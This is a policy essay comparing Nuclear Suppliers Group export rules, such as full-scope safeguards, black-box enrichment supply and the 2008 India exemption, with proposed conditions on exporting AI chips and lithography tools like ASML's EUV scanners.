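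Auditors might be able to check a chip's location without a visit. The auditor's computer sends a challenge that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Belfield writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would answer a few microseconds late, but light travels only about a kilometre in that time. The real delay would be tens of milliseconds, which makes such a diversion easier to detect than he implies.

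The danger depends on how chips are used, which a register of their holders doesn't record. The most ambitious condition would therefore be a national system for regulating frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable models. In Belfield's version, developers would notify the government before a very large training run and later have to submit a risk assessment. They would also report on their security, and outside experts would test models before release. Owners of large data centres would provide usage reports, which auditors could check.

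Someone would have to certify that a country's system worked. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor individual companies and facilities, as the IAEA does. He contrasts it with an earlier proposal for an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, as the UN's aviation agency does for air safety. A country certificate would be convenient for a licensing official in The Hague because it gives a simple yes or no. Facility inspections would give better evidence, because a government could pass good laws and then fail to apply them to its most important company.

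Requiring a good regulator in the fab's own country would not be enough for tool sales, because that country could regulate its developers strictly and still export most of its AI chips to countries that do not. The most useful condition would require the fab to declare its output and register every AI chip, and require its government to allow exports of those chips only to countries with a certified system.

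### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

The fullest proposal for such a condition is the Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield wrote in September 2024 and posted in July 2025. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that failed to comply with the standards of a proposed International AI Agency. A state that later complied could have its case reconsidered. Belfield models the agreement on Article III of the NPT, with the new agency in place of the IAEA.

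He sets out four phases. In the first, companies would create the chip register. The second phase would add records of who is responsible for each chip and random audits of suppliers, from fabs to data centres. In the third, members would require security features in the chips themselves. One possible feature limits how fast chips can exchange data, which makes it hard to combine them for a very large training run. Members could sell these restricted chips to countries that did not qualify for the normal ones. Members would not withhold chips from states outside the agency until the fourth phase.

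Belfield says little about chipmaking tools. The proposed agreement would cover the most advanced ones, but all four phases concern chips. This focus makes sense because developers who want to stay at the frontier have to keep buying new chips, so members can review a country's conduct before each large order. A scanner, by contrast, works for a decade or more after a single sale.

However, chip controls do not constrain a country that makes its own chips, and a condition on tools would help there. The two conditions could work together, with the one on chips applying to many countries and the one on tools to the few with advanced fabs. The main buyers of EUV machines now have their fabs in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Japan, so toolmaking states would mostly be asking friendly governments, and each other, to accept inspectors. That might make the first agreements easier to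 reach, though they would not include the country that worries toolmaking states most.

Belfield acknowledges three drawbacks. Controls encourage smuggling, more efficient training methods and rival supply chains. They also divide the world into countries that are allowed a powerful technology and countries that aren't, a division that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent. Finally, they could worsen relations with China. He replies that the existing export controls already create all these problems, whereas his agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way in. This is a fair reply to someone who accepts the present controls, but it won't persuade anyone who wants to abolish them.

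Two other proposals would control production more directly. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose combining a global register with export controls on chips and tools, monitoring of key materials, and limits on how many chips fabs may make. The 2025 draft treaty on artificial superintelligence would have an international body monitor chip production and track new AI chips until they reach declared data centres. Researchers rather than governments wrote both proposals, with the aim of stopping the largest training runs, not just putting conditions on them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group stresses that it has no mechanism for limiting supply, so a quota for fabs would go well beyond the nuclear model.

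### A trigger with nothing to set off

The main objection to supply conditions for AI is that the trigger list works only because the safeguards it triggers already exist. When a state sells a centrifuge, the buyer accepts safeguards that the IAEA has defined and that trained inspectors apply. AI has no international inspectorate and no agreed standard that a toolmaking state could write into an export licence.

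National rules don't fill the gap. Ansari compared the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that each relied on developers to report how much computation they used. None had an independent technical way to check those figures or to find unreported training runs. A toolmaking state that required buyers' countries to have a verified national system today would have to refuse all of them, and would not meet the requirement itself.

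The technology isn't ready either. Ansari rated 20 kinds of hardware-based control and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. These include meters inside chips and mathematical proofs of what a training run did. Ansari cites one estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Even if work started promptly, the whole process would take five and a half to eight years.

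Defenders of supply conditions answer that nuclear inspection was not ready at the start either. According to Belfield, the IAEA began in 1957, its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the model agreement for full-scope safeguards dates from the early 1970s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply in 1992, and the IAEA strengthened its inspections from 1997. The NSG describes its conditions and the IAEA's safeguards as closely interdependent. Suppliers need inspectors to check buyers' promises, and a buyer is more willing to admit inspectors if it gets a reactor in return.

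The dates only partly support this reply. Inspection and supply rules developed over the same decades, but inspection usually came first. The IAEA was more than a decade old when the Zangger Committee first met, and the rule that made full-scope safeguards compulsory came about twenty years after the model agreement. Canada supplied India with a reactor before any international inspectorate existed, and had little more than India's promise to rely on. In Belfield's own plan, members would likewise build the register and audits before they started withholding chips.

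A better precedent for toolmaking states is the inspections some suppliers arranged themselves before the IAEA was ready. In the 1950s the United States wrote inspection rights into its own nuclear cooperation agreements, and during the 1960s it began transferring the work to the agency. Paragraph 4 of the guidelines still provides for checks between supplier and buyer when the IAEA can't act. The Dutch government could similarly start with declarations and exposure counts from the fabs that buy EUV machines, and hand the task to an international body if governments ever created one. These checks would cover the number of AI chips but not their use, and the licence should not be presented as doing more.

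Critics of an "IAEA for AI" also say that governments do not agree on the danger and that software is too intangible to inspect. Belfield answers that tests of new models will provide evidence about the danger, and that training needs large, visible buildings full of expensive hardware. The second answer is stronger for fabs and scanners. Tests may show that a model can help an attacker, but governments can accept this and still disagree about whether to restrict everyone's access to chips.

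### Conditions or named countries

States that make chipmaking tools now control exports largely by destination. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) says it aims for a common, non-discriminatory standard, and that requiring full-scope safeguards helps provide one because they rest on an international system of verification. Nuclear-weapon states are exempt from this requirement, so the standard is uniform only among other states. Any other state that wants reactor equipment knows it must sign a safeguards agreement and admit inspectors.

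This gives buyers a reason to change their behaviour. A country that can earn access may decide to accept inspectors, whereas one that can never qualify gains nothing by doing so. Buyers can also support a general rule, while China would never endorse one that named it. In 1995, according to the NPT Briefing Book, a conference of the NPT's parties called for full-scope safeguards as a precondition of new nuclear supply. Most of those parties were potential customers, not suppliers.

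However, officials can apply controls on named countries today, without waiting for an inspectorate, because the licence application states the destination. These controls also guard against a buyer who meets every formal condition while planning to cheat, as Iraq did. This matters more for scanners than for reactor fuel, because the buyer has to keep replacing the fuel.

Conditions on a buyer may also fail to serve the supplier's aim. If the United States wants to keep China's armed forces behind its own, no inspection of Chinese data centres would satisfy it, because even lawful military use would be unwelcome. Refusing China by name would then be more honest than inventing a condition China could never meet. A sham condition would also make other buyers doubt the real ones.

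Belfield defends his agreement partly as a way for China to regain access to chips, but he also expects the International AI Agency to consist of American allies, without China. A country can't earn a certificate from an agency that won't assess it, so the agency would have to inspect facilities in non-member countries, much as the IAEA inspects some facilities in states outside the NPT, and China would have to admit its inspectors.

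A supplier can set general conditions and still keep the right to refuse, as the NSG does. The Dutch government could go on refusing EUV licences for China while publishing the terms on which it would reconsider. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States should be willing to accept the same terms for their own fabs and data centres, or China could reasonably dismiss the terms as a pretext. The Dutch would also have to be willing to sell if China met the terms, probably against strong American objections.

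## How are enrichment plants sold, and could lithography machines be sold the same way?

The five main conditions in the NSG guidelines apply to everything on the trigger list, including ordinary power reactors. When members sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment, they are also supposed to demand more of the buyer and withhold the knowledge needed to build a second plant. ASML already withholds much of the knowledge needed to copy its lithography machines, though it does so to protect its business.

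### Why these plants get stricter rules

A government that owns an enrichment or reprocessing plant can make weapons material soon after it decides to. It could even do so without breaking the NPT, by leaving the treaty on three months' notice and keeping the plant. In *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology*, McGoldrick (2011), a former American negotiator of nuclear cooperation agreements, gives this as his first reason for treating such plants as a special case. He adds that reprocessing plants are expensive to inspect and that hidden centrifuge plants are hard to find. Owning either kind of plant may also help officials who want a bomb win the domestic debate, and may prompt neighbours to build a plant of their own just in case. He sees little evidence that power reactors have this effect.

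The reason about neighbours applies fairly well to advanced fabs, but the first reason doesn't, because the owner of an EUV scanner is still several steps from harming anyone.

### From "restraint" to a list of criteria

For more than thirty years, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule on selling sensitive plants was vague. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2003) records that suppliers were to "exercise restraint" in selling them and to encourage buyers to accept multinational plants. Suppliers were strict in practice, and according to McGoldrick, no member had transferred the technology for such plants since the 1970s to a state that lacked it, apart from some help that Russian organisations reportedly gave Iran.

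In 2004, after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network, which had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, President George W. Bush proposed turning this practice into a ban on selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state without a full-scale working plant. Most members rejected the ban because it would have permanently divided countries into those with the technology and those without. France instead proposed criteria that any state could meet. The United States held out until 2008, then accepted the criteria and asked for three more. Suppliers would sell only on terms that prevented copying, would consider whether a sale might destabilize the region, and would sell nothing to a country that had already promised not to have such plants.

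Members tended to object to conditions that might affect them. Canada wanted to be able to buy centrifuges, improve them and compete with the seller. South Korea, which had made a promise of that kind to North Korea in 1992, opposed the third American request. Turkey feared that suppliers would class its region as unstable. Argentina and Brazil refused to make sales depend on the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. South Africa thought NPT membership should be enough. The Netherlands, home to part of Urenco as well as to ASML, said it could not accept criteria that denied the technology to states in good standing.

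Members had a nearly complete draft by November 2008 but adopted the new rules only in June 2011. The United States dropped the clause that troubled South Korea, and Argentina and Brazil could rely on their joint inspection agency instead of the Additional Protocol. Horner, in *NSG Revises Rules on Sensitive Exports*, reports that the final rules also dropped the tests of regional stability and of a credible need for the plant. Suppliers may instead consider "any relevant factors" at their own discretion. Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, calls the result a "patchwork compromise" between states that feared the spread of know-how and states that feared discrimination.

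The table lists the six criteria in paragraph 6, as given in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016).

| What the buyer's state must do | Nearest counterpart for a scanner |
|---|---|
| Belong to the NPT and comply with it fully | None, without a treaty on AI |
| Not be under IAEA scrutiny for a serious safeguards breach | None, without an inspectorate |
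| Follow the NSG guidelines and report effective export controls to the UN Security Council | Export controls on AI chips and tools |
| Sign an agreement with the supplier's government on non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and retransfer | An agreement on what the fab may make and who may buy it |
| Commit to agreed standards of physical protection | Security for the fab's AI chips and the toolmaker's designs |
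| Commit to IAEA safety standards and follow the main safety conventions | Ordinary industrial safety rules |

The buyer must also have full-scope safeguards and either the Additional Protocol or an approved regional arrangement. Suppliers should be especially cautious if more than one member has refused dual-use goods to organisations in the buyer's country. A toolmaking state could copy the rule on refusals immediately, because it requires only a shared record of them.

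A state that meets the criteria is "eligible" to buy enrichment equipment. An American official told Horner that this did not amount to a right. But under paragraph 7 suppliers may not override the rights of eligible states, and many governments read the NPT as giving them a right to enrich. Toolmaking states would not face that argument, since no comparable treaty promises access to lithography, but they would still face the complaint about discrimination. In 2008 the Dutch government argued that only bad conduct should disqualify a buyer of enrichment equipment, which is hard to reconcile with its refusal to sell EUV machines to China on any terms.

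### Selling a plant without the know-how

Paragraph 7 covers only enrichment, and its main requirement is black-box supply, meaning the buyer can run the equipment but does not learn how to copy it. For enrichment methods that had worked on a significant scale by the end of 2008, suppliers should avoid sharing design and manufacturing know-how as far as practicable. They should also get the buyer to accept terms that do not allow it to replicate the plant. The buyer still receives the information that its regulators need and that its staff need to install and operate the plant safely.

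Black-box terms have two exceptions. Companies from different countries may develop a new enrichment method together and share what they learn, but black-box terms apply before anyone deploys a prototype. The partners in a joint enrichment company may also share its technology among themselves. The first exception addressed Canada's objection. It would also suit toolmakers, who could continue joint research into the next generation of lithography.

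Suppliers should also seek a legally binding promise that the buyer will not enrich uranium above 20 percent in the plant, or in any other plant based on the same technology. The 2003 text allowed higher enrichment with the supplier's consent, but the 2016 text has no such exception.

The supplier is supposed to design the plant so that breaking the promise would be difficult. The piping determines how many centrifuges the gas passes through in succession, and a plant for reactor fuel needs relatively few. To enrich the uranium much further, the operator would have to rearrange the pipes or send the product through again, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. But the cap restricts only the plant's output, not its capability, and uranium at 20 percent has already had about nine-tenths of the separation work needed for weapons grade.

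Black-box supply was common before 2011. Urenco had built a plant in the United States on these terms, Russia had supplied centrifuges to China, and the French company Areva was using Urenco's technology without access to the classified designs. The American official told Horner that black-box terms were already the industry standard worldwide, and said it was "very useful" to write them into the guidelines. The designs were valuable as well as dangerous, so the sellers had their own reasons to keep them secret.

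McGoldrick, whose study Areva partly funded, doubts that the same arrangements would suit every buyer. How much stays hidden depends on the technology, the contract and the security at the site. At the American plant, Urenco employees who were US citizens had access to design knowledge. Laser enrichment may not suit black-box supply at all, since the operator has to tend the lasers closely. The buyers in these cases could all enrich uranium already, so their experience is little guide to what engineers working for a buyer new to enrichment might learn from running such a plant for twenty years.

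### A scanner is already close to a black box

A chipmaker that buys an EUV scanner learns to use it but not to build it. ASML keeps the detailed designs and much of the software to itself, and relies on suppliers for knowledge it may not fully have. TRUMPF, a German supplier, trains ASML's engineers to do more than 95 percent of the service work on its equipment without help. It supports them by telephone for the rest and keeps a warehouse of parts near ASML. A fab that lost ASML's help would probably lose the help of such suppliers too.

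Toolmaking states could adopt the black-box rule for EUV with little change to how ASML does business. The rule would mainly prevent future exceptions, such as a sale in which a large customer demanded manufacturing know-how as part of the deal. It would not stop an employee or a supplier from stealing designs, as Khan did at Urenco.

Lithography machines and centrifuges differ more after the sale. A modern centrifuge can spin for years unopened, so the seller's secrecy prevents copying but doesn't make the buyer depend on regular service. Lithography machines "require constant maintenance", according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). TrendForce reports that ASML's finance chief said the company had employees inside its Chinese customers' fabs.

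Dutch export licences cover maintenance as well as sales, as BusinessLIVE (2024) explains, so the government already has the legal means to use this dependence. In 2024 the United States pressed it to do so. That August, van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*, passed on a Bloomberg report that the Dutch would let some licences lapse at the end of the year. These covered maintenance and spare parts for ASML's best immersion machines in China. (The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, also proposes a ban on servicing.)

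The Dutch government could use service licences for more than punishment by renewing them each year only if the fab had filed its declarations and admitted inspectors. A single sale would then lead to a continuing relationship, rather like the supply of reactor fuel. The condition could also cover scanners that ASML sold years ago, which new export rules would miss. Owners would object, with some justification, that they had bought their machines under different terms. France made the same argument in 1975 about nuclear contracts already signed.

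### How long would a machine run without support?

There is little published evidence on how long a lithography machine would keep running without parts and maintenance, so a government that expected a fab to close within weeks could be badly wrong. BusinessLIVE reports only that the machine would stop working "at some point". Evertiq's *ASML*, an article on what would happen to chip production if China invaded Taiwan, asserts that EUV machines would stop working without their technicians, but it doesn't give a time either.

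How long the scanners kept working would depend largely on how well the owner had prepared. A fab could stockpile parts, train its own engineers, and strip some scanners to keep others going. Immersion machines would probably last longer than EUV machines, because they are simpler and there are more old ones to take parts from. A neglected scanner might lose accuracy before it stopped working. Its owner could then still print chips for cars but not advanced processors, which is roughly the result a toolmaking state would want.

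ASML may have a faster method. Evertiq repeats a Bloomberg report that the company told the Dutch government it could disable its EUV machines remotely. The article does not explain how this works or whether an owner could prevent it by disconnecting the machine. McGoldrick describes a similar proposal by Geoffrey Forden and John Thompson of MIT for a multinational enrichment plant in Iran, fitted with mechanisms that could disable or destroy it. A remote switch might deter a buyer from seizing or misusing a scanner, but it would give every customer a reason to look for a supplier without one.

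Withdrawing service also hurts the supplier. According to Fortune, China was ASML's second-largest market in 2023. Once the engineers leave, ASML and its government can no longer observe the machine, and the owner has little left to lose by breaking its other promises. The threat is therefore most useful before anyone carries it out. A toolmaking state would do better to withhold upgrades first, then certain parts, and to end all service only after a serious breach.

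### Is there a counterpart to the 20 percent cap?

The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or weapons material, but the 20 percent cap on enrichment separates the two. Lithography has no equivalent dividing line, because a scanner prints phone processors and AI chips in the same way, and only the pattern on the mask differs. A limit on resolution or overlay strict enough to prevent AI chips would also prevent modern phone processors.

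A toolmaker could target AI chips, which use much larger dies, by reducing the area that a scanner prints in one exposure. But designers could get round this limit by joining more, smaller dies in one package. ASML's newest EUV machines print only half the usual area at once, for optical reasons, and this will not stop chipmakers from using them for AI.

The closest existing counterpart to the nuclear undertaking is the US end-use control on tools for making advanced AI chips. The buyer could add a binding promise to make no such chips, or no more than a stated number. Like the nuclear undertaking, the promise should cover any fab that later acquires the machine.

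Checking it would be much harder than checking enrichment. A single sample of uranium enriched above 20 percent proves a breach, however small. In the earlier example of a fab with ten EUV scanners, reaching the old American reporting threshold would take 43,000 AI chips. Their main processors would take up about 2,400 wafers, less than 1 percent of the fab's annual output. An inspector who looked at a few dozen wafers would probably miss them.

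The toolmaker could make cheating harder by building scanners that work only with registered masks, which inspectors would approve for each product. As with the nuclear rule on plant design, the owner would have to tamper with the equipment to break the promise, and ASML's engineers might notice on their next visit. But chip designers would have to show an outsider their layouts, and the fab might try to pass off an AI mask as an approved one. Governments would also have to decide how to class a graphics processor that suits both games and AI. A registered-mask system might work for a fab that had agreed to make only car chips and phone processors, but it would be much less useful in a general fab with hundreds of customers.

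### Jointly owned fabs

The oldest remedy in the guidelines is shared ownership. They ask suppliers to encourage buyers to accept a plant with foreign partners instead of a purely national one. McGoldrick considered making this a requirement, but found that its value depends on who runs the plant. At Russia's enrichment centre in Angarsk, other countries hold small stakes and have no real part in running it, so a similar plant elsewhere might be little safer than a national one. A plant owned by a consortium in which no country had a majority would be harder to misuse, especially if foreign staff worked there around the clock, because people who operate a plant understand what is happening in it better than visiting inspectors do.

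The German government went further and proposed an enrichment plant on land outside any single country's authority. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) calls this one of the more unrealistic proposals, but says black-box technology could work in such projects. Secrecy matters even inside a multinational partnership, since Khan took his designs from a multinational company.

Chip companies already own some fabs together. TSMC owns 70 percent of a fab in Dresden, and the European companies Bosch, Infineon and NXP share the rest. TSMC is in charge, so the arrangement is closer to Angarsk than to a balanced consortium. For joint ownership to serve as a safeguard, a fab would need foreign partners with access to its order book and masks, so that they would notice if it started making undeclared AI chips. Chipmakers would object to this as they would to inspectors. McGoldrick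 likewise expected the nuclear industry to be reluctant to share its technology.

A jointly owned fab would be safer than an enrichment plant in one respect. If the host government seized it and the foreign partners left, the scanners would eventually need parts and engineers that the host could not easily replace. A seized centrifuge plant might run much longer without outside help.

Shared ownership could also give countries a reason not to build their own plants. McGoldrick writes that the Angarsk arrangement seems to have persuaded Kazakhstan and Ukraine to do without enrichment, though it did not persuade Iran. It helped that fuel was cheap and easy to buy, so few countries had an economic reason to enrich their own uranium. A toolmaking state could offer a country a guaranteed share of a foreign fab's output in place of its own EUV machines. This would work well for a country worried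 about shortages of car chips or phone processors, but poorly for one that wanted AI chips. Reactor fuel is still far from being weapons material when it reaches the buyer, whereas AI chips are what the controls on scanners are meant to limit. The guaranteed share would need conditions on how the buyer used the chips.

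## What did the 2008 exemption for India do to the rule?

In September 2008 the NSG allowed its members to sell nuclear goods to India, even though India keeps part of its nuclear industry closed to inspectors and so fails the full-scope safeguards rule. The rule still applies to every other country it covered before, and India has largely kept the promises it made in return for the exemption. But the exemption has no clause that would end it automatically, even if India tests another weapon, and it probably weakened American objections when China sold more reactors to Pakistan.

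### What members may sell to India

The full-scope rule covers India because India first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and the NPT counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that did so before 1967. The exemption, published as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), sets aside paragraphs 4(a), 4(b) and 4(c) of the trigger-list guidelines, which contain the full-scope rule, the exception for safety equipment and the exception for contracts older than the rule. For dual-use goods, the exemption also sets aside two provisions under which officials consider whether a buyer has full-scope safeguards and whether it runs nuclear plants outside them.

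Members may therefore sell India goods on both lists, but only for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. The other conditions still apply, including those on physical protection and retransfer. A supplier may sell fuel for an inspected reactor in Rajasthan but not for an uninspected one at Kaiga. In effect, the NSG returned to the Zangger Committee's older, narrower approach for India.

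The governments based the exemption on seven "commitments and actions" by India. Four concerned its own nuclear programme. India would separate civilian facilities from military ones, bring its new safeguards agreement with the IAEA into use, accept an Additional Protocol for the civilian facilities, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests while working towards a treaty against producing fissile material for weapons. The other three concerned exports. India would not transfer enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lacked it, and would run an effective export control system and follow the NSG guidelines. Several of the seven only continued existing Indian policy.

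At each annual meeting, members must tell one another which trigger-list exports to India they have approved. The text invites but does not require them to share information about their own agreements with India. Squassoni (2008) points out in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* that the text does not provide for the periodic review of India's conduct that members had reportedly considered.

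### From the 2005 statement to the first Vienna meeting

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to "work to achieve full civil nuclear energy cooperation with India" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, 2010). He wanted closer ties with a rising Asian power. In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which allowed nuclear trade with India on several conditions, including that the NSG first agree to it by consensus.

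India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, had meanwhile chosen which facilities to open to inspection. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*, he offered 14 of India's 22 power reactors in March 2006, six of which were already under safeguards. He excluded the other eight and two fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they burn. His communist allies opposed the deal because they didn't want closer relations with the United States, and in July 2008 he faced a confidence vote, which he won by 275 to 256. The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement on 1 August.

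Five days later the United States sent the NSG a draft exemption with no conditions on trade, as India wanted. The 45 member governments met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August, and Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance. In their joint statement, reproduced in *NSG statement by the ‘Gang of Six’* (Varadarajan, 2008), the six accepted that India needed energy and offered to work towards an exemption. They argued that the proposed amendments drew on UN resolutions, members' own laws and existing supply agreements.

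New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, counted around 50 proposed amendments in a press release that Varadarajan (2008) posted as *Fifty amendments for the Indian draft waiver at the NSG*. The opposition went well beyond the six. The news agency IPS reported that at least 15 to 20 members had suggested changes, and it listed Sweden, Finland and Denmark, but not the Netherlands, among the governments working with New Zealand. The main proposals would have ended trade after a new Indian nuclear test, banned sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India, required an Additional Protocol, and set up a regular review.

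The Arms Control Association's *Revised U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Is Inadequate* noted that many of these conditions were already in the Hyde Act. The United States was therefore asking other suppliers to accept weaker terms than its own companies had to follow. Diplomats quoted by Dawn said that after the meeting failed, the American ambassador in New Delhi told envoys from the six countries that Washington was shocked and India felt betrayed.

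### The dispute over a new test

The hardest question was what would happen if India carried out another nuclear test. The six wanted nuclear trade to end automatically. India refused, and Varadarajan (2008) reports in *Thirty words that saved the day* that Russia and France also disliked the idea because they did not want a committee to make that decision for them.

Two days before the second meeting opened on 4 September, Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released confidential answers from the Bush administration. In them, the administration said that American promises of reactor fuel would not protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. New Zealand and Ireland asked why the NSG should accept weaker conditions than the United States had.

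Germany, which chaired the group, had been urging India to set out its non-proliferation policies in a public statement. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, did so on 5 September, restating India's moratorium on nuclear tests. India would not let the NSG attach his statement to the exemption, so the members compromised by basing their decision on India's commitments "as reiterated by India on September 5, 2008". Argentina and Brazil, which wanted to protect their own access to enrichment technology, got the words "without prejudice to national positions thereon" added. Indian officials thought this loosened the link between the exemption and the statement.

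The final text requires members to meet if any one of them thinks circumstances call for it. Each government can stop its own exports, but a collective cut-off requires consensus, so a single supplier could block it. On enrichment and reprocessing, the text refers to the guidelines' existing paragraphs, which at the time asked suppliers to exercise restraint.

India accepted the draft shortly before midnight on Friday, 5 September. At 2 a.m., Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and China had still not agreed. *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* (Varadarajan, 2008) quotes an Indian official who said the holdouts would be a problem as long as they stayed together, but that "none of them wanted to be the last man standing". American and Indian officials lobbied them one at a time. China gave way first and New Zealand last, and the NSG adopted the exemption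 on Saturday.

A European diplomat said his government had agreed "very reluctantly" after pressure "at the highest levels". It had also received assurances that no member currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment, and that members would consider India's compliance before approving any sale. Several governments repeated these assurances in national statements, but the exemption itself does not include them.

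New Zealand declared that it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India conducted a nuclear test, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, warned that India and NSG members had conflicting expectations. Indian officials thought they had secured the means to limit the damage from a test, including a fuel reserve and access to the world market, while NSG members thought they could isolate India again if it tested. American companies would probably be the first to stop supplying India. Squassoni notes that US law would require exports to stop unless the president waived the requirement, while other suppliers could continue.

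### Did India keep its side?

Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, called the exemption a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework". The best support for her view was that India was not going to give up its weapons to join the NPT, and isolation had not stopped it from building them. Two Democratic members of Congress, Edward Markey and Ellen Tauscher, had argued before the meetings that an unconditional exemption would amount to the NSG voting itself out of existence. Critics also objected that India would get the main benefit of NPT membership without joining, and that other states would ask for the same.

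India put the last of the eight newly offered reactors under safeguards in 2014, meeting its own deadline, and its Additional Protocol took effect the same year. Inspectors can now check that imported uranium stays in civilian use. They still cannot inspect the weapons programme, which is why the Arms Control Association expected the Additional Protocol to be largely symbolic. India also aligned its export lists with the NSG's. There is no public evidence that it has sold enrichment or reprocessing technology, but it had a fairly good record on this before 2008 too.

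Most of the trade has been in uranium, from countries including Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada. In 2008 India's reactors were running at little more than half their capacity, mainly because they lacked fuel, and imports largely solved the shortage. Australia said in 2008 that it would keep refusing to sell India uranium, but it signed an agreement in 2014. Japan signed one in 2016 and recorded its view that it could end cooperation after an Indian nuclear test.

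The United States lobbied the most for the exemption, but its reactor sales to India have been disappointing. Russia had negotiated an agreement for four more reactors before the NSG decided, and later began building four at Kudankulam. American and French companies had not started building any by the end of 2025. A major obstacle was a 2010 Indian law that exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* reports that many observers thought the law inconsistent with an international convention on nuclear damage that India had signed.

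India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. This is weak evidence that the exemption discourages testing, because Pakistan has not tested since 1998 either and received no exemption. The risk of losing imported fuel presumably gives India another reason not to test, but the planned fuel reserve would reduce that risk.

SIPRI estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2009 and about 180 in 2025, an average increase of roughly seven a year. Its estimate for Pakistan rose from about 60 to 170 over the same period. These figures show neither the sudden Indian expansion that some critics feared nor restraint. Because eight Indian reactors remained closed to inspectors, outsiders can't tell how much of the domestic uranium freed by imports went towards weapons.

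The six governments eventually got something close to one condition that India had refused, a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology. The Arms Control Association reports that the prospect of general criteria for all buyers had helped the United States talk others out of this ban. The criteria adopted in 2011 require NPT membership, so India does not qualify. India complained that members were taking back part of the bargain.

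### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan, like India, has never joined the NPT and keeps part of its nuclear industry outside safeguards. By the time China joined the NSG in 2004, it had built one power reactor for Pakistan at Chashma, in Punjab, and had agreed to build a second. The full-scope rule does not apply to agreements made before a government joined, so both reactors were allowed.

China later agreed to supply a third and a fourth reactor at Chashma, which began operating in 2016 and 2017. It argued that an earlier framework agreement with Pakistan covered them too. The United States replied that China had not mentioned further reactors when it joined the group, and that China needed an exemption like India's. China did not ask for one and went on to build two much larger reactors near Karachi. Work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began at the end of 2024. All these plants are under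 IAEA safeguards, but Pakistan's military facilities are not.

The exemption for India probably made China's reactor sales to Pakistan easier to defend politically. Pakistan announced the deal for the third and fourth reactors in October 2008, a month after the Vienna decision, and the United States was badly placed to complain about a supplier bending the rule for a strategic partner. But the exemption did not create China's legal argument. China could have made the same argument if the NSG had rejected the exemption, and its nuclear trade with Pakistan was already decades old.

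Toolmaking states could prevent this kind of dispute fairly easily. If they exempt existing contracts, each government should publish a list of its contracts when it joins, with the number and type of machines still to be delivered. A general promise of future cooperation would not qualify for the exemption. Without these limits, a government could use one old agreement to justify lithography sales for decades.

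### India's blocked application

The exemption let NSG members supply India but did not make India a member. The United States announced in 2010 that it would support Indian membership. India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. At the Seoul meeting that June, China insisted that new members belong to the NPT, and several other governments wanted to agree on criteria for all non-NPT applicants before considering India. The members have not reached a consensus since. India was still gathering support in June 2026, when Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" to its membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*.

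Membership would give India a say in future rules and a veto, which it could use to keep Pakistan out or to stop the group from withdrawing India's own exemption. So governments that had accepted nuclear trade with India still had reason to refuse it membership. The exemption did not settle what a state outside the NPT must do to be treated like one inside it, and the group faced the same question again in 2016.

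### American exceptions for fabs in China

The United States has made exceptions to its own chip controls for companies from friendly countries. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan had fabs in China when the October 2022 restrictions began. The United States first gave them temporary permission to keep importing American tools, and later gave their plants "validated end-user" status with no end date.

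The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) explains that a plant with this status could receive approved American goods without its suppliers applying for export licences. A committee of several US departments decided who qualified. Under its published rules, it considered whether an applicant had a record of civilian use and would accept on-site reviews by American officials. These criteria came close to a condition of supply for chipmaking tools, though officials also needed China's permission to visit.

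In August 2025 BIS removed three plants from the scheme, effective 31 December: one owned by Samsung, one owned by SK Hynix, and the Dalian plant that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. TSMC's plant in Nanjing was not in that rule, but The Star's *Washington approves TSMC chip shipments to China* (2026) reports that its status ended on the same day. In its announcement, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS called the scheme a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. It did not accuse the plants' owners of misusing their tools. BIS promised licences for running existing fabs in China, but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology.

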